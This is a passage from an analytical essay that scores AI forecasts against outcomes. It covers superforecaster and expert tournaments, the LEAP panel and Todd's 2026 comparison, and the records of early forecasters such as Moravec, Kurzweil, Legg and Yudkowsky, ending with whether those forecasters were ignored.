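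In both fields, the experts expected more technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, which moved quickly, but less accurate on climate technology, which did not. One possible explanation is that experts understand how a technology could advance but give too little weight to the obstacles. Superforecasters start from the usual rate of change, which works well for most questions but badly in a field that is speeding up.

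Individually, the participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow trends or rare events that didn't happen, which suits both rules. Assuming no change would have forecast AI benchmarks poorly, but extending the trend would have avoided some of the worst errors on training costs. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

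#### Forecasts of advanced AI

Participants in the tournament also forecast when a single system would meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour Turing test with a hostile questioner and learning a difficult Atari game from about 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median date was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. On another question, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and AI experts gave 9%. But only nine AI experts answered the first question and only five answered the second, so one or two different participants could have changed the experts' medians noticeably.

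The superforecasters' long-range answers were also hard to reconcile. They gave about a 21% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of general AI by 2050. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 13% chance of general AI by 2070, even though that deadline was twenty years later. The second question had a somewhat different standard, requiring cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Even so, the gap suggests that many had no settled view.

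So far, accuracy on the short-term questions hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much risk they thought humanity faced from AI or anything else by 2100. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

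### Forecasts for 2025

By the end of 2024, people with an interest in AI were forecasting benchmarks much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, which was much faster progress than most researchers expected. Most of those who had worked in AI had five years of experience or less.

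| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
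| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark medians were close, with Cybench the main exception. The overall FrontierMath median of 40% was close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it.

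The respondents did worse on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Revenue was almost twice their forecast. An outdated starting figure explains some of the error, since revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But revenue then grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

They were also too confident about revenue. Some gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did. On two of the benchmarks, about 87% did, so those ranges were slightly wider than necessary.

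Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives those forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% every time.

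Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. Those who expected it sooner tended to give higher benchmark forecasts. The other group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone can also expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think human-level AI is decades away, because benchmarks leave out much of what people do at work. One year of forecasts therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's timeline.

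### The LEAP panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people roughly once a month. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* reports that the panel has 60 superforecasters and over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies. LEAP also surveys members of the public. Because it asks everyone the same questions repeatedly, it can show whether people have changed their minds, which the surveys of AI researchers could not.

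The panel's forecasts for some benchmarks soon proved too slow. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than predicted, but the gap is less dramatic than it sounds because the set had only 15 problems and the model solved five. A reader pointed out that the earlier leading models had solved only one problem each, but three between them.

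METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the tasks would take a skilled person. A LEAP survey that began on 20 April 2026 gave the record as 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters expected 3.5 and the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

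By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. On the same measure, they expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts' forecast. Since the summer of 2025, they had also changed their minds more than the experts had about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The ranking from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to which group to trust now.

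The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates for artificial general intelligence of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that general AI exists, an outcome to which both groups gave a median chance of 80%. The experts therefore gave roughly a 40% chance of general AI by 2050, and their overall 50% date is closer to 2058. Under the study's demanding definition, AI must outperform a professional in the top tenth at 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

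A question about what the panel will agree on is different from a question about what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute confused the two in *Introducing LEAP*, its introduction to the panel, and corrected the text after readers noticed the error.

### Todd's comparison of October 2026

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who had joined the LEAP panel, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly expected advances sooner than they came, and Todd thought they were only slightly wrong.

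In one of Todd's examples, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted, but the best score was already 40% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's measure, where he predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and most people predicted three.

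Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued. Second, he misjudged how scores rise on hard benchmarks. Low scores tend to grow by multiplication, so a rise from 2% to 4% is more like a rise from 10% to 20% than one from 10% to 12%. A forecast that adds two points every few months will therefore be far too low.

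Todd has a stake in the conclusion. In March 2025 he had published an article arguing there was a significant chance of general AI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone's forecasts were too slow makes that article look better. He was open about his own failures, including his forecast for the Millennium problems, but admitting that he underestimated progress is comfortable for someone who argued that AI was coming soon.

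His selection of questions favours the same conclusion. Most of his examples are benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue, which all moved unusually fast and depend on the same models. He also scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, too early to show that any of them had predicted too much progress. He acknowledged that his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies might still prove too high.

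The conclusion about company leaders is the weakest part of the comparison. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave numerical answers to the same questions on the LEAP panel, but company leaders mostly made public remarks, so a reviewer has to decide which remarks to count and what they meant. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. That delay is at most a year, but events could take up to three times as long as predicted. If the same ratio held over longer periods, a leader's forecast of five years would mean five to 15 years.

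Company leaders also expected the most change of any group, and people who expect rapid change will look accurate whenever a field moves fast. Climate experts likewise expected the most change in the 2022 tournament, but their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Company leaders may have been more accurate because they knew things others didn't, but Todd's comparison doesn't show whether that was the reason or whether they were habitually optimistic in a period of fast progress.

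Most of the forecasters Todd discusses, across nearly every group and including Todd himself, correctly expected AI to have little visible effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. This was easier to forecast than the other subjects, since anyone who assumed no change would have got it right. The small effect is also compatible with the errors about revenue. Revenue of $100 billion a year is only about a third of one per cent of American GDP, so AI companies could outgrow almost every forecast without much effect on the national figures.

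## The people who predicted rapid progress, and their full records

A fairer test of whether early predictions of rapid AI progress were ignored starts with a rule for whom to include and keeps everyone who meets it, however their forecasts turned out. Searching instead for predicted dates that now seem plausible would find only the successes. A suitable rule is to include anyone who made a dated public forecast, before 2013, of human-level AI by about 2030.

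This rule includes three of the founders, whose predicted dates passed decades ago. It also includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researchers Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Shane Legg. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, also qualifies.

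| Forecaster | Year made | Forecast | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1960 | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | Too fast |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines that can design better machines by about 1978 | Too fast |
| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Artificial intelligence "substantially solved" within a generation | Too fast |
| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Machines equal to people within forty years | Open |
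| Vernor Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 2001 | Smarter-than-human AI from his own team, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Too fast |
| Ray Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Ben Goertzel | 2006 | A "positive Singularity" in ten years, given enough effort | Date passed, condition disputed |
| Shane Legg | 2009 | Roughly human-level AI, with a mean date of 2028 | Open |
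| J. Storrs Hall | 2011 | AI replacing scientists and other thinking professions within a decade | Too fast |

Six of the ten dates have passed without human-level AI. The other four are still open, mainly because they fall close to the present. Even this list is biased in the forecasters' favour, since it contains people readers still remember. Many participants at the AGI-11 conference gave similar dates, but hardly anyone now checks their other predictions.

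### Brain estimates and computer prices

Moravec worked out the details of an argument that several of the others also used. He estimated how much computing the brain does, extrapolated the trend in computer prices to find when a machine that powerful would be affordable, and expected the software to follow.

His estimate started from the retina, the best-understood piece of the nervous system. In a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, he reckoned that the retina detects edges and movements about ten million times a second. A robot's vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, and the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. Multiplying these gives:

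10⁷ × 10² × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second

Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) had used a lower figure of 10¹³ calculations a second. It projected this much power in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Both milestones came early. In 2008 IBM's Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ calculations a second for roughly $100 million, a hundred times the projected power at ten times the projected price. By 2017 a graphics card costing about $700 could do 10¹³.

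Moravec was less successful at predicting the machines' abilities. His publisher described the 1988 book as predicting human equivalence within forty years, or by 2028, but in *Robot* (1999) he gave 2040. His forecast had moved twelve years later in eleven years, much as Good's did in the 1960s. Judged by the 2040 date, Moravec would no longer meet the rule.

He also had a good explanation for AI's slow progress. He pointed out that between 1960 and 1990, AI researchers mostly worked with about a million instructions a second, because as computers got cheaper, each researcher got a small one. He correctly expected faster progress once their programs had more computing power. But he also expected robots to develop in roughly the order that animals did, gaining the abilities of a lizard, then a mouse, a monkey and finally a person. Instead, AI in 2026 can prove theorems, while robots are still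 slow at folding laundry.

In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence," and added, "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He relied on the same hardware trend, but he thought superhuman intelligence might come from a large computer network, from people working very closely with computers, or from biology, as well as from AI. He admitted that it might never come if single neurons did far more computing than most scientists believed, because computers might then be ten billion times too weak.

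Vinge's essay describes four routes to the event he predicts and gives a window of 25 years, so it offers little reason to prefer 2030 to 2050. The event is also harder to achieve than human-level AI. Today's systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so they would have to improve considerably by 2030 for him to be right.

Kurzweil put the brain's computing much higher than Moravec did. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second:

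10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to do this by 2019. That year a graphics card at about that price did roughly 10¹³ ordinary calculations a second, or 10¹⁴ of the less precise kind that neural networks can use, so he was too optimistic by a factor of 200 to 2,000. He expected the software to take about another decade and to come largely from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

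Forecasters who disagreed widely about the brain's computing power still gave similar dates. Kurzweil's estimate was 2,000 times Moravec's 1988 estimate, a difference of about eleven doublings. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, that amounts to about sixteen years. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about the brain by a factor of 100 and miss the date by only a decade, so a nearly correct date is weak evidence that the brain estimate was accurate.

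In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, and he hasn't changed the date since.

### Kurzweil's other predictions

Kurzweil also made enough predictions about ordinary technology for people to check how reliable he is. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people replied to him directly, including Olivia Schaefer, who rated every prediction. Another group rated the predictions through the volunteering site Youtopia. The software engineer Dan Luu later scored a different set, a Wikipedia list that Kurzweil's admirers had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy.

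| Who judged | Predictions | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% | – |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% | – |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Luu | Wikipedia list | 7% | – |

Some of this spread comes from vague wording, which Kurzweil read more generously than anyone else. People also disagreed about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so a trivial correct prediction offset a bold wrong one. Carl Shulman added in the comments that many of the predictions depended on the same trend in computer chips and would tend to succeed or fail together.

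Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. He thought even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, because the predictions were more specific than a yes or no. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he replied that he had no decent way to work it out because the predictions were so varied and ambiguous.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, and the volunteers judged most of them false. *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a hostile forum post, reproduces two of the worst, which were that nearly all roads would have automated driving systems and that life expectancy would be over one hundred. His predictions about software were more accurate. A reader of the 2013 assessment noted that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived just in time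 for 2019, although the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect them. Kurzweil also wrote that "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms" would be in wide use, and he was right about the neural nets.

Luu blames the misses on a habit of applying one idea, accelerating exponential growth, to almost everything. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year and would gain more than a year annually within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year. By 2016, fifteen years after the original prediction, he had pushed the second date back eighteen years, to 2029. His forecast of human-level AI by 2029 is the same kind of extrapolation, so his record on life expectancy is a reason to treat it with caution, though his record on software is better and is a reason not to dismiss it.

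### Legg's reasons and his later statements

Legg, then a researcher at University College London, explained his 2009 forecast more fully than most. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from the same month, quotes much of the explanation. Legg expected computers doing 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020, and concluded that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore". He saw finding the right algorithms as the remaining problem.

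Research on the brain gave Legg grounds for optimism. Neuroscientists had found signs that parts of the brain learn by reinforcement, changing behaviour according to whether rewards turn out better or worse than expected, and computer scientists already had algorithms that did this. The cortex was harder, and Legg doubted that neuroscientists would explain it soon enough to help. He guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to do the cortex's job. These are programs that learn patterns at several levels and use them to predict how a sequence will continue.

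This was a good guess about the kind of program. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which had learned to predict the next word in a text and could write fairly coherent paragraphs. But none of the methods Legg listed, such as deep belief networks and liquid computation, became the basis of such models. He was also too optimistic about hardware. The first supercomputer to reach 10¹⁸ operations per second on the standard ranking did so in 2022, and such machines are still rare.

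The blogger who quoted Legg thought the whole approach was mistaken. The blogger argued that human intelligence was not algorithmic, so programmers had no template and would probably take longer. Whether or not the brain is algorithmic, engineers have since built programs that do advanced mathematics.

In a written interview with Alexander Kruel, Legg also said that a team of people would probably scale up a human-level system before it could improve itself, and AI has developed that way so far. Asked what achievement would put human-level AI within five years, he suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from what it saw and apply its understanding of one game to another. Legg's company, DeepMind, spent years on games, but the most general systems came from training on text.

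The interview also suggests that Legg's range of dates was less settled than the 2009 curve implies. He told Kruel that the chance of human-level AI would reach 10% by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, whereas the curve reaches 90% in about 2037.

#### The proto-AGI forecast

On 31 December 2011 Legg also forecast "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", so by the end of 2019. He expected it to have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all learned, and to solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

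By the deadline, separate programs had learned each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them. The closest early match was DeepMind's Gato, announced in May 2022. Its single network could caption pictures, hold a simple conversation, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it didn't process sound, so it didn't fully match the description. If Gato is counted anyway, the forecast was about two and a half years too early.

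Legg predicted that he would see such a system, so his prediction was wrong even if, as some people argue, a determined team could have built one in 2019 and nobody tried very hard. He also helped to run one of the few laboratories that could have built it.

#### Minimal AGI

Legg's recent forecasts concern "minimal AGI", which only has to match a typical person. In the December 2025 interview that The Decoder covered, he expected it in roughly two years and full AGI three to six years after that. Aigazine's *DeepMind scientist puts 50% odds on minimal AGI by 2028* reports that he was also recruiting an economist to study the economy after AGI. By November 2026 he had become more confident, though Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* describes the 65% figure as provisional.

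Legg's forecast of 2028 looks about to come true, but only if "roughly human level AGI" meant in 2009 what he now calls minimal AGI. It may have, since a typical person is a natural standard for "roughly human", and few people can write symphonies or devise scientific theories, abilities Legg now reserves for full AGI. However, he introduced the distinction long after making the forecast, and the lower standard is the one that fits the old date. He now expects full AGI between about the end of 2030 and the end of 2033, which his 2009 curve puts at roughly the 70th to 80th percentile. If he originally meant something closer to full AGI, the forecast would be somewhat too early but far from a failure.

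His new probability is also much higher than the old curve implies. Under the 2009 curve, if human-level AI hadn't arrived by the end of 2026, it would have about a one in eight chance of arriving during 2027. Legg gives minimal AGI a 65% chance. Seventeen years of progress could justify some of that increase, and an easier target could explain the rest. Either way, the forecast of 2026 is a new one, though it has the same date as the old one.

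### The Extropians, Goertzel and Yudkowsky

Many of these ideas circulated among the Extropians, an online group of technological optimists in the 1990s. Yudkowsky, Hanson, Minsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom took part. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, describes the group as eager to advance every technology as fast as possible and to get rid of governments.

In 1995 seven of them, including the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. These included indefinite human lifespans and machines that would consume asteroids and reproduce. Neither exists in 2026, so any predicted date before then was too early. The forecasts are more useful as evidence of the group's general optimism than as evidence about AI. That optimism matters here because someone who expects every technology to arrive soon will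 be right about any that does.

A short argument about AI also went round the list. *Nanotechnology*, a member's letter of November 1996, starts from computers doubling in power every eighteen months. Once computers do the research, the letter argues, each doubling will take eighteen months of their own subjective time, and they will think twice as fast after each one. The doublings would therefore take:

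18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if nothing except thinking speed limits research. Chip designers also have to build factories and test the chips, and the next doubling may be harder than the last. *Interesting Pieces of the Future*, a post by a nineteen-year-old member in 1999, describes a scenario in which an AI improves itself overnight and solves nanotechnology less than a day later.

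Goertzel's best-known forecast was conditional. In 2006 he gave a talk called *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*. He wanted large-scale funding for general AI, and favoured a design that combined several components, such as logical reasoning and evolutionary learning, in one system. Ten years later general AI did not exist, but he could fairly reply that nobody had funded the project on the scale he asked for. When large sums did arrive, they mostly went into neural networks, so his design has never been tested at the scale he wanted. Because this kind of condition makes a forecast hard to refute, its author deserves only modest credit if AI arrives by another route.

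#### Yudkowsky's early dates

Yudkowsky gave some of the earliest dates on the list. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) collects them as evidence that he tends to make dramatic claims with too much confidence. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet would exist "no later than 2010". He thought someone was virtually certain to misuse the nanotechnology deliberately, so he wanted superintelligent AI to come first.

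In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his own institute's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute planned a new programming language for it, called Flare, and promised in the documentation that Flare would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. In 2005 he was still looking for a very small number of brilliant programmers to build the system. Garfinkel found no clear sign that this work had contributed to modern AI.

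Yudkowsky has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that Yudkowsky's account of those years is mostly about failing to see how dangerous AI could be and doesn't address the mistaken dates or the overconfidence.

#### The 2008 debate with Hanson

The later evidence is more mixed. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated Hanson about how AI would develop. Yudkowsky pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team whose few deep insights would let it rewrite itself and rapidly overtake the world. Hanson expected slower and more widely shared progress, driven more by computing power and accumulated content.

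Garfinkel thinks the following years favoured Hanson, since large amounts of computing power and data turned out to be central. But Hanson also made bad predictions. He expected AI to make use of Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Zack Davis pointed out in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) that language models learned to use ordinary writing first. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture could produce human-level intelligence.

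In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said Yudkowsky had done better on how soon AI would matter and on whether general methods would beat specialised ones. He thought Yudkowsky had done worse on the idea that nine people in a basement might take over the world, because AI projects now cost billions of dollars.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that small teams had still made major advances. OpenAI had perhaps 30 staff when it released GPT-2, and fewer than ten of them built it. Ten months after Habryka's objection, Davis counted 290 names on GPT-4's contributor list. Habryka accepted this as evidence against his view but still expected small groups to stay within about a year of the leaders.

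Judging the debate this way is risky, because nearly anyone can explain afterwards why events fit their outlook. Daniel Kokotajlo, who shares many of Yudkowsky's views, agreed that Yudkowsky has almost no forecasting record. Their later forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad are clear enough to score. In early 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky's forecast was also more accurate than those of the AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, though he too thought the result unlikely.

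#### The replies to Garfinkel

Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the worst examples, and that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that most people have no embarrassing record because they never made a big claim, and that for someone breaking new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is probably overconfident, but thought the main value of such people was showing others which ideas to take seriously. He pointed out that the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade.

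Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at DeepMind, answered that the probabilities often matter. Preventing other catastrophes is worth about a ten-thousandth of what it would otherwise be if AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, but more than half if the risk is below 50%. A funder choosing between reducing AI risk and preventing other catastrophes therefore has to judge the probability as well as the originality of the argument.

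Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how far to trust Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly. His examples still stand. Originality is not enough to support the second premise, which is about forecasting. Yudkowsky saw early that AI would be important, but he also gave dates for it that were badly wrong.

### Two readings of how futurists have done

A few famous forecasters may be a poor guide to how well people predict technology decades ahead. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy, looked for futurists whose fame didn't depend on having been right. He chose the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and used only their non-fiction. The research company Arb gathered 475 files, about a third of that non-fiction, and scored hundreds of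 predictions for accuracy and difficulty. The difficulty scores ranged from things already generally known to things that no existing trend suggested.

Asimov got about half of his long-range predictions right, Clarke did about as well but with less impressive successes, and Heinlein got about 35% right. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would study documents and read books on their phone screens. He also expected transparent cubes showing three-dimensional television. Karnofsky thought the three were mediocre as a group but far from hopeless. He thought modern AI forecasts deserved to be taken more seriously, since much more work had gone into them. He called Kurzweil "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits".

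Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that every one had a poor record. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu thinks they applied a few big ideas to subjects they knew only superficially and seldom learned from their mistakes. He contrasted them with people who had deep knowledge of their fields, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who scored 50%, and the early leaders of Microsoft. Luu counts the futurists' record against current attempts to predict the distant future (*Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*).

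Both samples have problems. Luu acknowledges that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he already knew they had done well. One of Karnofsky's readers suggested that his three writers may have stayed famous partly because their ideas aged well. The scores also depend heavily on interpretation. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because Heinlein was discussing ordinary people retiring to the Moon. A reader of Karnofsky argued that it was right, since Sputnik flew eight years later. The same reader persuaded Arb that Heinlein's prediction of central computer control for all aircraft was not a clear success.

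The two also disagree about what counts as a good score. Karnofsky was impressed by Asimov's 50% because the predictions were bold. Nobody can compare that score with Yegge's 50% without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Bryan Caplan, an economist in Luu's sample, scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions.

Muehlhauser's impression in *Futurism's Track Record* (2014) was that educated opinion usually underestimates what technology will eventually make possible, and that futurists do better on that question but often expect things too soon. Futurists also seemed no better than others at predicting social effects or which products will sell. This description fits much of the evidence on both sides, including Kurzweil's predictions about captions and translation. The forecasts of Good and Simon will also fit it if human-level AI arrives in the next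 few years.

This is an achievement, but it is easy to overstate. A prediction that something will happen eventually can come true at any time and never clearly fails. The second premise holds only if some people predicted the timing correctly.

### Whether the reasons held up

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all expected progress because cheaper computing would make AI much more capable. That reasoning was sound, and the success of large neural networks supports it. Their estimates of the brain's computing power also turned out to be surprisingly close to a useful scale. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3, the 2020 model that could write convincingly on most subjects. A computer matching Moravec's later estimate of the brain would need about a hundred years to do that many calculations, and one matching Kurzweil's about six months.

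However, Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, while these calculations were used to train a model. GPT-3 was also well short of human level. The match could easily be a coincidence, and the brain estimates alone don't explain why human-level AI should arrive in 2029 rather than ten years earlier or later.

Nobody on the list publicly expected the leading systems to come from large neural networks trained on ordinary text. Moravec expected them to come from robots, Kurzweil from brain scans, Yudkowsky from a design worked out by a small team, and Goertzel from a combination of components. AI could write and program before it could tidy a room, so someone who expected robots to develop like animals would also have got the order of events wrong, even if they had the final date right.

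Hanson put more weight on content than Yudkowsky did, but he expected human-level AI to take a century or more. Legg came closest to getting both the reason and the date right. He named computing power and learned models that predict sequences, and gave a decade in which they would appear. But he expected general ability to come from perception and games, and a company other than DeepMind first showed how much general ability training on text could produce.

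## Whether the early forecasters were ignored

The third premise is that other researchers and the public systematically ignored the people who forecast rapid progress. Whether this is true depends on what "ignored" means, because a forecaster can fail to persuade people without being ignored.

In the plainest sense, people ignore a forecast when they never read it or never respond to it. Other reactions can feel much the same to the forecaster. Readers may mock the argument without answering it, agree in private but say nothing in public, or give the forecaster money while planning mostly around someone else's dates. They may also reject the argument for stated reasons, as Hanson did when he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. Readers who do this may be mistaken, but they have not ignored the forecast.

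Most writers get little attention whatever they predict. To show that people systematically ignored forecasters who expected rapid progress, one would have to show that these forecasters got less attention than those who expected slow progress, had similar standing and argued equally well. For example, if professors in 2005 didn't read a self-taught blogger who expected AI by 2020, that would suggest a bias against early dates only if they did read self-taught bloggers who expected it in 2150.

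### Prizes, bestsellers and investment

Few of the ten forecasters listed in the previous section were obscure. Minsky and Simon both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Simon also won the Nobel prize in economics. Harvard University Press published Moravec's *Mind Children*, and Vinge presented his 1993 essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium.

Kurzweil had a large audience. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which he repeated his date of 2029, was a New York Times bestseller, and Bill Gates praised it on the cover. Time magazine ran a cover story on his ideas in 2011. Google hired him in December 2012 as a director of engineering to work on machine learning and language.

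Legg's forecast was less famous, but investors backed DeepMind, which he co-founded the following year. Its early investors included Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, and Google bought it in 2014. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gives the price as $500 million. He also notes that Vicarious, another young AI company, had reportedly raised $72 million, and that OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion.

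Book sales and investment don't prove that people believed the predicted dates. Readers can enjoy a book about the future without changing their plans, and Google may have valued Kurzweil for his earlier work on speech and text recognition. Venture investors often back companies they expect to fail, because one large success can pay for many losses. Legg's investors evidently took his ambition seriously, but they may not have agreed that human-level AI would arrive by about 2028.

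Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) also became a bestseller, and Gates and Musk both recommended it. Bostrom did not predict that advanced AI would arrive soon, and he wrote that the dates in expert surveys gave too little weight to late arrival. The book's reception is therefore better evidence of how people responded to the idea that advanced AI could be dangerous than of whether they listened to early predictions of rapid progress, though people often cite it as proof that they did.

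### How researchers received the idea

The evidence of neglect comes mainly from universities. Legg told MIT Technology Review in 2020 that talking about general AI in the early 2000s had put a researcher on the lunatic fringe, and that when DeepMind started in 2010 people at conferences still rolled their eyes. Legg benefits from this story, since early scorn makes DeepMind's later success more impressive. But his account is consistent with the caution that Nils Nilsson described among researchers who remembered the field's failed predictions.

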